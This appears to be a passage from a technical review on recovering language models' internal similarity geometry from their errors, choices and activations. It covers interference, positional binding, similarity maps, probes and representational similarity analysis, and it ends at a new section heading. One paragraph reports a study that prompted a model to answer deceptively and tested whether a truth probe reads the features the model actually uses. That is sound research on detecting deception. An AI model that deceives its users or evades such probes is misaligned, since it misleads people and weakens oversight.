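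These correlations are between averages over many trials, so they are much larger than correlations over single trials would be. Suppose that accuracy falls steadily from 90% for the least similar distractors to 70% for the most similar. Over 4,750 single trials, similarity and correctness would correlate at about −0.14. If we sorted the same trials into ten equal bins and correlated the bin averages, the correlation would strengthen to about −0.95, because averaging removes most of the chance variation. The figures therefore show a consistent trend, but not that similarity predicts the outcome of a given trial.

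The search task also provides little evidence about the finer geometry. Since the cosines depend mainly on whether two objects share a feature, sorting the trials by cosine is nearly the same as sorting them by shared features. A researcher could sort by shared features without access to the activations, as Campbell and colleagues did.

Distractors similar to the target caused false alarms when the target was absent and misses when it was present. If the evidence for a purple heart were the sum of every object's overlap with it, a purple star and a blue heart would add to that evidence whether or not the purple heart was present, so the model would give more false alarms but fewer misses. Similar distractors must therefore have some further effect, such as making the evidence noisier.

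### Choices and confidence

A second task separates the internal geometry from the properties of the picture. The model received an image of 4 to 12 coloured squares with letters on them, followed by a single colour, and had to name the square most similar to that colour. Savietto and colleagues made concept vectors for 100 hues, spaced evenly around the colour wheel. In the models, these vectors formed an uneven loop, with the greens packed closely together. The similarity between vectors fell as the hues moved up to 90 degrees apart on the wheel, then rose slightly at larger distances. The three models' similarity tables correlated with each other at 0.93 or more.

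They compared two ways of predicting the model's answers: distance on the colour wheel, and the cosine between concept vectors. As a measure of the model's confidence, they took the logit of its answer minus the average logit of the other answers. They computed the lead in similarity in the same way and correlated the two:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted from hue | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
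| Choices predicted from concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Correlation of hue with confidence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of concept vectors with confidence | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The two predict the choices about equally well, but the concept vectors predict confidence much better. Someone trying to infer the models' representation of colour only from which squares they chose could not tell whether the colours lie on an even circle or an uneven loop. The logits can distinguish these shapes.

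The comparison between hue and the concept vectors is not quite fair, however, because Savietto and colleagues assumed that similarity falls linearly with distance on the colour wheel, whereas the cosines follow a curve. Part of the concept vectors' advantage may come from that curve rather than from the uneven spacing of the colours. Fitting a curve to the hue distances would show how much of the advantage it explains.

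### Superposition and interference

The representations of red squares and red circles overlap because both are red. Unrelated features may also overlap, because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. A layer with 4,096 units has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

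The cost is interference. Let a_i be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let z_i be how strongly the feature is active. The activations are the sum of all the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. If a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product with a_i, it gets

r_i = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j cos(a_i, a_j)

Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.6 instead of 0. A layer that treats any feature with a reading above 0.5 as present will wrongly detect feature 1.

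But overlap does not have to cause errors. If the layer reads feature 1 with the direction (1, −0.75) instead, the result is 1 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for feature 2. This direction has length 1.25, so it magnifies noise by 25%. In general, separating two features with cosine c in this way multiplies noise by 1/√(1 − c²), which reaches 3.2 at c = 0.95. Whether overlapping features cause mistakes therefore depends on how well the later layers separate them and on how much noise there is.

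### Predicting which combinations fail

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, assume that language models separate features imperfectly, and use the angles between concepts to predict which combinations a model will get wrong. They measure each concept separately and never run the model on the combination to make the prediction. For a set of n directions, their measure of interference is

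CI = max_i (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

If three directions have cosines of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.1 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third, then each direction's cosines with the other two add up to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. CI is the largest sum divided by the number of directions, which is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. With only two directions, CI is half the absolute cosine between them.

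Lu and colleagues tested this measure on three kinds of task. The simplest is SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which they used to train small transformers from scratch. The second is two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They included a question only if the model could answer both steps separately. In the third, the model had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. Here they measured the overlap between the activations for the English question and a set of directions typical of the other language.

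To score the predictions, they ranked the items by interference and computed the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the model's failure rate. These are some of the results, with the SCAN network that had the strongest correlation:

| Task | Random ranking | Ranking by interference | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
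| SCAN, 12 units wide | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.21 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.29 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

The correlations in the table are over single items. When Lu and colleagues sorted the two-step questions into bins, the correlation was about −0.86, which again shows how much averaging strengthens the correlation. The method also worked in other models. For the two-step questions, the single-item correlations were −0.15 in OLMo-7B and −0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. In the recall task, interference beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 comparisons across two further models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which may recall some facts directly in Chinese because its training data contained so much Chinese text.

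These are real forward predictions, but they depend on how the researcher measures the angles. Activations for different types of question form separate clusters, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before computing cosines. The correlation for two-step questions was −0.21 with this step and +0.18 without it. They explain that clusters with higher cosines also contained easier questions, which hid the negative relation within each cluster. That is a good reason for the correction, but someone who did not know about the clusters would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

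It is also uncertain whether the interference itself causes the failures. A fact's obscurity might make its representation less distinctive and also make it harder to recall in Dutch. Lu and colleagues could check for this kind of explanation only in SCAN, where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 SCAN settings, interference correlated with correctness more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did.

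In a further experiment, they trained networks on the same SCAN data from different random seeds and kept 75 of them. If each network's own geometry determined its failures, its own interference ranking should predict those failures best. On average, it beat about 41 of the 74 rankings from other networks, compared with 37 expected by chance, a small but statistically significant difference. The networks got 98.6% of the commands right, so there were few failures to predict. Still, the rankings' predictive power seems to come mostly from what all the networks share, such as the task and the training data. An intervention that prevented a failure by moving two overlapping directions apart would be better evidence that the overlap causes it.

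### Errors of position

Language models also have to bind things together when they read. Given a text in which Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a model has to connect each person with the right food. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three signals that models use to find the answer:

- The positional signal encodes where in the list the pair stands, such as second.
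- The lexical signal encodes the word in the question, such as "Ann", and leads to whatever the text pairs with it.
- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer word in the text.

Normally all three signals lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with an intervention. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the run on the first. The positional signal then leads to jam, because Ann comes second in the second text and jam is second in the first. The lexical signal leads to ale, which Ann loves in the first text, and the reflexive signal leads to pie, the answer to the second prompt.

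In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional signal worked well at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring places in the list, and became rarer with distance. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharp, and either had little effect on a neighbour or none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula for the logit of the answer at place i:

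Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, N is a normal curve centred on i_P with standard deviation σ, and each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights of the lexical and reflexive signals vary with their places, and σ is larger in the middle of the list. With σ = 0.5, the positional signal one place away from i_P is 14% of its peak. With σ = 2, it is 88%, so the signal barely distinguishes adjacent places.

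The formula scored 0.95 for its match with Gemma 2 2B's answers, where 1 means identical probabilities. An exact position alone scored 0.44, and a blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question was about. More than half of the improvement therefore came from letting neighbouring positions overlap. The three signals appeared in all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

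The errors in this experiment occur because the intervention makes the signals conflict. In ordinary use, the sharp signals can correct the blurred one, so a model may encode position poorly and still answer correctly. Errors that cluster on neighbours would therefore be good evidence of a blurred positional code, but their absence would not rule one out. In a very long text, the correction may fail. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the items, the lexical signal weakened, and with 10,000 tokens of filler the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except at the first place. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

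### The cost of generalising

Similarity between representations is also useful, because it lets a model apply what it knows about one thing to another. Nurisso and colleagues calculated how this benefit trades off against mixing items up in the simplest model with their limit ε, where two items have similarity 1 if they are within ε of each other and 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of all items within ε of any given item.

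To test identification, show the model two items and then one of them again, and ask which it was. If the other item is out of reach, which has probability 1 − b, the model is right. If it is within reach, the model has to guess:

p_I = (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

To test generalisation, show it a new item and ask which of the two is closer. If only one of them is within reach, which has probability 2b(1 − b), that one is closer and the model is right. Otherwise it guesses:

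p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½(1 − 2b(1 − b)) = ½ + b(1 − b)

With n items, the chance of correct identification becomes (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb), which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large:

| Share within reach (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

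The model generalises best between two items when b is 0.5, but it then has only a 25% chance of identifying one item among eight. This could explain why models have trouble with crowded pictures. It doesn't directly explain illusory conjunctions, because Nurisso and colleagues assume that the model does not build its representations from separate parts such as colour and shape.

The same trade-off appeared in an image classifier trained on birds. The more weight the training gave to judging which species were close relatives, the worse the network became at telling species apart. The researchers changed the training and observed the effect on both abilities.

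Nurisso and colleagues also used errors to infer how models represent years. They asked three language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models did worse as that year moved away from both birth years, and Nurisso and colleagues inferred that the models represent two years as similar only when they are within about 70 to 80 years of each other. But a model without this limit could make the same errors if it compared distances by their ratio. Suppose the two people were born in 1580 and 1620. The year 1630 is 50 years from one and 10 from the other, a ratio of 5, while 1900 is 320 and 280 years away, a ratio of only 1.14, so the model would do worse for 1900. Measuring the similarity of the activations for different years would help decide between the two explanations.

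### Is the overlap arbitrary?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata questions the evidence for superposition. He returns to a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. A car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, which they took as a sign that the network was storing the feature wherever there was room. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car feature. He argues that neurons that respond to several things mostly combine related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

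Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easy to interpret. He also did a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main job. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

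inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a related question by measuring how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by only 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5% against 37.9%, but about twenty times as many in total. Even if most neurons have a clear meaning, a single prediction may therefore depend on a great many of them.

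The essay is mainly about neurons, whereas the studies of interference measure angles between directions, which can each involve many neurons. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can represent several features without superposition, for instance when the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. So even if Cammarata is right about the classic examples, that doesn't undermine the measured angles or the predictions that Lu and colleagues and Savietto and colleagues made from them.

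The explanation may change. Savietto and colleagues' results fit the essay well, since a red square and a red circle overlap because both are red. Lu and colleagues attribute their results to superposition, but their experiment with different seeds gives some reason to doubt this. One network's ranking predicted another's failures nearly as well as that network's own ranking did. If networks placed unrelated features wherever there was room, separately trained networks should place them differently, and a ranking borrowed from another network should be a poor guide.

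Overlaps between features can look random or reflect how the items are related. Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network that had to store 50 items in 10 dimensions. When they trained it only to reproduce its input, it spread the items' directions as far apart as it could, and the remaining overlaps looked random. When they trained it to judge which items were close together on a circle, the overlaps matched the items' arrangement on the circle.

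A network could confuse two items whose directions overlap, but the confusion shows that the items are related only if the overlap comes from a property they share. A researcher who has only the errors can look for the difference by retraining the network from other random seeds. Confusions from a shared property should mostly remain, while those from arbitrary overlaps should mostly change.

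## How much of a language model's internal similarity can be recovered from its choices?

If separately trained networks share much of their geometry, a map inferred from one model's behaviour may look accurate only because it describes what all models have in common. Schiekiera and colleagues could check for this because they measured both behaviour and hidden states in eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their trials included 12.5 million forced choices of two related words out of 16, and 5 million free associations.

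### From counts to similarities

Each model's answers fill a table with one row per cue and one column per response word. In the forced choice, every noun in the 5,000-word vocabulary except the cue appears as an option once per cue, so a cell contains 1 if the model picked the word and 0 if it didn't. Two cues count as similar if their rows are similar. "Dog" and "cat" are similar if the model picks many of the same words for both, even if it never picks "cat" for "dog".

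Some words are popular answers to almost any cue, which is a form of response bias. Schiekiera and colleagues reduced its influence by replacing each count with a weight:

weight(i, j) = max(0, ln( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ))

Here P(i, j) is the share of all picks that fall in the cell for cue i and response j, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares of the whole row and column. Every cue has about 626 picks, so the weight of a pick is simply ln(5,000/c), where c is the number of cues for which the model picked that word. Suppose it picked "leash" and "engine" for 50 cues each, "pet" for 200 and "thing" for 2,000. Three rows might then contain these weights:

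| Cue | "leash" | "pet" | "thing" | "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4.61 | 3.22 | 0.92 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 3.22 | 0.92 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. It is 0.59 for dog and cat and 0.03 for dog and car. If the rows contained only ones and zeros, the values would be 0.82 and 0.41, because the shared answer "thing" would count as much as "pet".

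Schiekiera and colleagues recorded the hidden-state activations at each word in four contexts: 50 ordinary web sentences (averaged together), a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the average over all words before computing similarities, because activations in language models tend to share a common direction that raises every cosine. For each layer, they then correlated these similarities with the ones derived from the model's choices, over 500,000 pairs of words.

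### How well the maps agree

They made the same comparison with three other sources of similarity. FastText is a set of word vectors learned from web text, and BERT is an older language model. The third source averages the hidden-state similarities over all layers of the other seven models. The correlations below are averages over models, layers and contexts, and the last two columns give the share of a word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states that are also its nearest neighbours on the map:

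| Source of the map | Correlation | 5 nearest | 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| Free association | 0.18 | 18% | under 18% |
| FastText | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| BERT | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |

A correlation of 0.43 means that the forced-choice map accounts for only about 18% of the variance in hidden-state similarity, though this is well above chance. The map recovers about 57 of a word's 200 nearest neighbours in the hidden states, compared with 8 expected from a random map. The correlation ranged from 0.08 in Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences to 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions. The average correlation rose from 0.37 for the least frequent third of the words to 0.47 for the most frequent third.

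The layer where agreement peaks depends on the context. With the task instructions, the forced-choice correlation was highest around layers 10 and 11. With ordinary sentences, it peaked at layer 42, but only one of the eight models, Gemma 2 9B, has that many layers, so this peak reflects a single model. Neighbour overlap is a better guide here. It peaked around layer 23 with ordinary sentences and between layers 8 and 12 with the other contexts. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that prompts about a single word focus the model's representation on that word's meaning, while averaging over sentences mixes the word's senses and topics.

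### Why forced choice works better

The two tasks produced almost the same number of answers per cue, 626 and 630, but in free association the models kept giving the same words. In 126 repetitions, a model gave only about 22 different words for an average cue, out of more than 18,000 that it used altogether. Many pairs of cues therefore share few or no answers. If "dog" yields "leash" and "bark" while "wolf" yields "pack" and "howl", then "dog" looks as unrelated to "wolf" in the table as it does to "tax".

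Forced choice makes the model compare every cue with every other noun, including distantly related ones. Two cues with 626 picks each would share about 78 by chance, give or take 8, so an overlap of 110 is clear evidence of a weak similarity that free association would probably miss. This explains why the two tasks score nearly the same on the five nearest neighbours but very differently on the correlation, which depends mostly on pairs of barely related words.

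Forced choice has this advantage, but it took two and a half times as many trials. Its results also depend on which words the researcher puts in the same list. The model can easily pick "leash" for "dog" when the other 15 words are unrelated, but it may pick "puppy" and "cat" instead if they are in the list. Each word appears with a given cue only once, so the table records only the result of that one comparison.

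### What other models already reveal

Other models' hidden states predicted a model's geometry much better than its own choices did. To see whether the choices added anything, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the hidden-state similarity of two words from all five sources. They used pairs from 80% of the vocabulary to fit the regression and pairs from the remaining 1,000 words to test it.

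With FastText, BERT and the other models, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance (R² = 0.569). Adding both forced choice and free association raised this to 58.7%, a gain of 0.018. The paper reports a larger gain, 0.022, from forced choice alone, and 0.002 from free association alone. The combined gain might be smaller because a useless extra predictor can lower R² on new words. But when the researchers repeated the analysis without subtracting the average activations, the mismatch was reversed, and the combined gain (0.010) was larger than the gain from forced choice (0.004). The figures probably average over different sets of layers or conditions. Whether the gain in the main analysis was 0.018 or 0.022, behaviour explained only about a twentieth of the variance that the other sources had left unexplained.

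Even this average depends partly on one case, Gemma 2 9B with ordinary sentences, where the gain was 0.159. This is one of 32 combinations of model and context, so it contributes about 0.005 to the average.

A map can correlate at 0.43 with the hidden states and still add almost nothing, because it may repeat what the other models have already supplied. If one predictor correlates with the target at r₁, a second at r₂, and the two with each other at r₁₂, adding the second raises R² by

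(r₂ − r₁ r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

With r₁ = 0.74 and r₂ = 0.43, the gain would be 0.18 if the two predictors were unrelated. It would fall to 0.02 if they correlated at 0.40, and to zero at 0.58. So most of the similarity recovered from the choices was probably common to all the models.

Schiekiera and colleagues relate this to the hypothesis that language models converge on a common, "platonic" geometry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) collects comparable findings from other fields, including odour perception and brain recordings. If a closed model resembles the eight in this study, averaging the hidden states of several open models would show how it arranges common nouns better than behavioural mapping would. The closed model's own choices are useful mainly for finding where it differs from the others.

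The choices do contain information about the individual model. Given one cue's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words, a simple classifier identified which of the eight models had produced them in 99.96% of cases, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. But a model can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to how it stores words, such as a habit of picking words near the start of the list. A more direct test would be to correlate each model's choices with the hidden states of the other seven. If those correlations were also about 0.43, the choices would have revealed only the geometry that the models share.

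### Odd-one-out choices

Psychologists use a similar task in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, used it to map 1,854 everyday objects. These form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and about 5,000 participants judged 0.14% of them, according to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*. A sample this small is enough only if fairly few properties determine the choices.

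The method gives each object a list of weights that can't be negative, most of them near zero. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that people treat objects i and j as the matching pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(x_i·x_j) / ( exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k) )

The third object supplies the context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine. Suppose the weights for "food" and "drink" are (2, 0) for the tomato, (1, 2) for milk, (0.5, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. The probability of pairing the tomato with milk is then 0.79 when the third object is the table and 0.07 when it is wine.

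Unlike ordinary scaling, which leaves the axes of a map arbitrary, this method largely fixes them, because most rotations would make some weights negative or spread them over more dimensions. The number of dimensions is less certain. *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* (Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues) gives 49 for the 1.46 million judgements of the original study, while later work with 4.7 million judgements found 66.

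In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave those 4.7 million triplets to two models, since replaced by newer ones. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human map. Most were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", but neither model had the separate dimensions for colours like red and black that people had. Both models were closed, so the researchers couldn't compare these maps with the models' activations. Comparisons with people generally don't test the maps against activations either. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 language models and compared the resulting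 maps with human ones, which measures how human-like the models' choices are.

Du and colleagues checked two open models on a subset of 48 objects. The similarities from choices correlated with those from activations at 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 in the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 7B. They conclude that behaviour is a feasible way to study closed models. But they had no baseline from other models, so the correlations may again mostly reflect geometry that models share. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama this was the last layer, whereas Schiekiera and colleagues found that, with task instructions, agreement was best at a much earlier layer.

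*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) studied VGG-16, an image classifier that can't answer questions. The researchers therefore computed its "choices" from the known activations in its second-to-last layer. In each set of three images, they treated the two with the largest dot product as the most similar pair. They used 20 million of these triplets, fewer than one in 100,000 of those possible with 24,102 images, and found 70 dimensions that captured 84% of the variance in the similarities between images.

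This shows that sparse choices can recover a geometry if they follow it exactly, but not whether a language model's choices do. The same approach could show how much of the gap in Schiekiera and colleagues' results comes from the method. A researcher could compute the two picks out of 16 directly from the hidden states, turn them into similarities in the same way, and see how far the correlation rises above 0.43.

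A recovered dimension can also be hard to interpret. One dimension from VGG-16 looked animal-related, but cages and mesh also scored highly on it. Mahner and colleagues found that people and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, with people relying more on what the objects were and the network more on how they looked.

### Answers from knowledge

These choices are judgements of similarity, not errors. Judgements and errors can follow different patterns, as they did for language models' number ratings and sums, and for people's similarity judgements and memory errors. A model could also choose words based on learned facts about them, even if their hidden states aren't close. Schiekiera and colleagues asked in their prompt for words that are "most similar or closely related" and gave "cat" and "leash" as sample answers for "dog". A model can pick "leash" because it has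 learned that people walk dogs on leashes.

The geometry at the cue word cannot determine the choice by itself. In the models that Schiekiera and colleagues tested, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the text before it. If the cue comes before the instruction, its hidden states are identical whether the instruction asks for words with a similar meaning or words that rhyme. The answers should differ, so later computation must determine which information affects the choice.

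Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, show how far answers and activations can separate. They used 2,539 triplets for which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For each of 32 language models, they measured how often the distances between activations, at the best layer, agreed with the human majority. For the models trained to follow instructions, they also asked the question directly:

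| Model | Activations agree with people | Answers agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

Only 4% of the smallest model's answers were invalid, so bad formatting doesn't explain its low score. Its answers can match its own activations on at most 64% of the triplets: 44% where both agree with people and 20% where both disagree. A map drawn from this model's choices would therefore badly misrepresent its hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B's answers and activations have equal scores, but this doesn't guarantee a better map, because they could disagree with people on different triplets. In the worst case, they would match on only 58% of the triplets.

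Du and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Qwen2-VL's choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but its activations correlated at only 0.42. The model may have used knowledge about the objects that those activations did not contain. They came from its vision encoder, before the language model had processed the image, so a later layer might have matched the choices better. For Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations came from the language model itself, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 for choices and 0.49 for activations.

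The map recovered from a model's answers also depends on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared maps built from feature lists, triplet judgements and pair ratings. A model's triplet judgements accounted for 80% of the variance in people's triplet map, but its pair ratings accounted for only 14%. People's three maps agreed more closely than the model's did. Newer models may be more consistent.

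Cases where distance and knowledge favour different answers would be more informative than a higher average correlation. One of Linhardt and colleagues' triplets asks whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat". Most people chose "meow", but in every model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the activations for "cat" were closer to those for "rat". If a model with this geometry answers "meow", its choice did not come from those distances. Researchers could collect many such triplets and change the activations for "cat" just enough to alter which word is closer, while still representing "cat". If the model's answers changed to match, that would be evidence that it uses the measured distances to choose.

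## When should one read errors, activations or both?

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that companies keep the weights and training data of many leading models private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. Researchers with full access can study behaviour, activations or both, and the methods differ in what they can find and how they fail. The newest method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences.

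| Method | Access needed | Can it find something nobody proposed? | Does the finding matter to the model's answers? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Answers, ideally with probabilities | Partly: scaling draws a map, but a person must interpret it | Yes, if the pattern is reliable | Different geometries can produce the same errors |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | No | Unknown without an intervention | It reads information the model doesn't use |
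| Representational similarity analysis | Activations or responses from both systems | No | Unknown | The test items create the agreement |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations | Yes | Unknown without an intervention | It misses rare features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Many activations, and two further language models to train | Yes | Unknown without an intervention | It invents details |

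### Information the model does not use

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of, and it can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. If a model stores only which word it is processing, the probe can learn that "table" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, and score well even if the model has no separate code for nouns and adverbs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations may also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

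In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang cautioned that reading a property from activations does not show that the model uses it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in that feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer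 than one.

Deleting features that were high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly changed 5.9%, and deleting random features changed 1.0%. The first figure is high partly because Tiwari and colleagues selected those features for their influence on the answer. The small overlap between the two lists is better evidence that the probe and the model rely on different features. Still, deleting the features that only the probe ranked highly changed about six times as many answers as deleting random ones, so the model uses them to some extent.

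Deleting what a probe reads can also make a property look less important than it is. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores a yes-or-no fact twice, as (1, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), so a new probe can still read the fact from the second number. If the model also uses the second number, its answers stay the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not need the fact.

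Jiang tested small networks that had to track a running state, such as whether a string of digits so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 3%. In one of these models, deleting the probe's direction alone had lowered relative accuracy by only 0.02%. A researcher should therefore fit a new probe after every deletion before drawing conclusions from the model's answers, although this check covers only information that a linear probe can read.

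### Agreement that comes from the test items

Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of distances without asking which features produced them. Suppose one network records only how round an object is, and another only how shiny it is, both on a scale from 0 to 10. A balloon scores 9 for roundness and 8 for shininess, a light bulb 7 and 9, a dog 2 and 2, and a tree 1 and 1. In a second set of objects, a tennis ball (9 and 1) and a knife (1 and 9) replace the light bulb and the tree. The distances are:

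| First set | Roundness | Shininess | Second set | Roundness | Shininess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon, light bulb | 2 | 1 | Balloon, tennis ball | 0 | 7 |
| Balloon, dog | 7 | 6 | Balloon, knife | 8 | 1 |
| Balloon, tree | 8 | 7 | Balloon, dog | 7 | 6 |
| Light bulb, dog | 5 | 7 | Tennis ball, knife | 8 | 8 |
| Light bulb, tree | 6 | 8 | Tennis ball, dog | 7 | 1 |
| Dog, tree | 1 | 1 | Knife, dog | 1 | 7 |

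The two networks have no feature in common, but their distances correlate at 0.89 for the first set because its round objects also happen to be shiny. For the second set, the correlation is −0.47. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false agreement a mimic effect and its dependence on the test items a modulation effect.

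They produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes, and another on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the class. The second network relied so heavily on the pixel that its accuracy fell almost to chance without it. But when the distances between the ten pixel positions matched the distances between the classes in the first network, the two networks' similarity score was about as high as that of two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those class distances.

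A network that relied on a small patch in the image matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. To match recordings from people, it was enough to place the pixels according to a hierarchy of categories, with those for animate things near each other and those for faces nearer still. Real photographs have a similar structure, since cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. Dujmović and colleagues therefore consider such confounds likely in published comparisons, though they have not shown that any particular result depends on one.

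If researchers know the confound, they can remove it statistically. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) uses a method from 2022 that estimates how much of each similarity table comes from similarity among the examples themselves, and subtracts that part. An unknown confound may survive this correction. It is safer to choose items that separate the candidate features, as the tennis ball and the knife do. This also applies to errors, because two networks can confuse the same animals for different reasons.

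### How much sparse autoencoders recover

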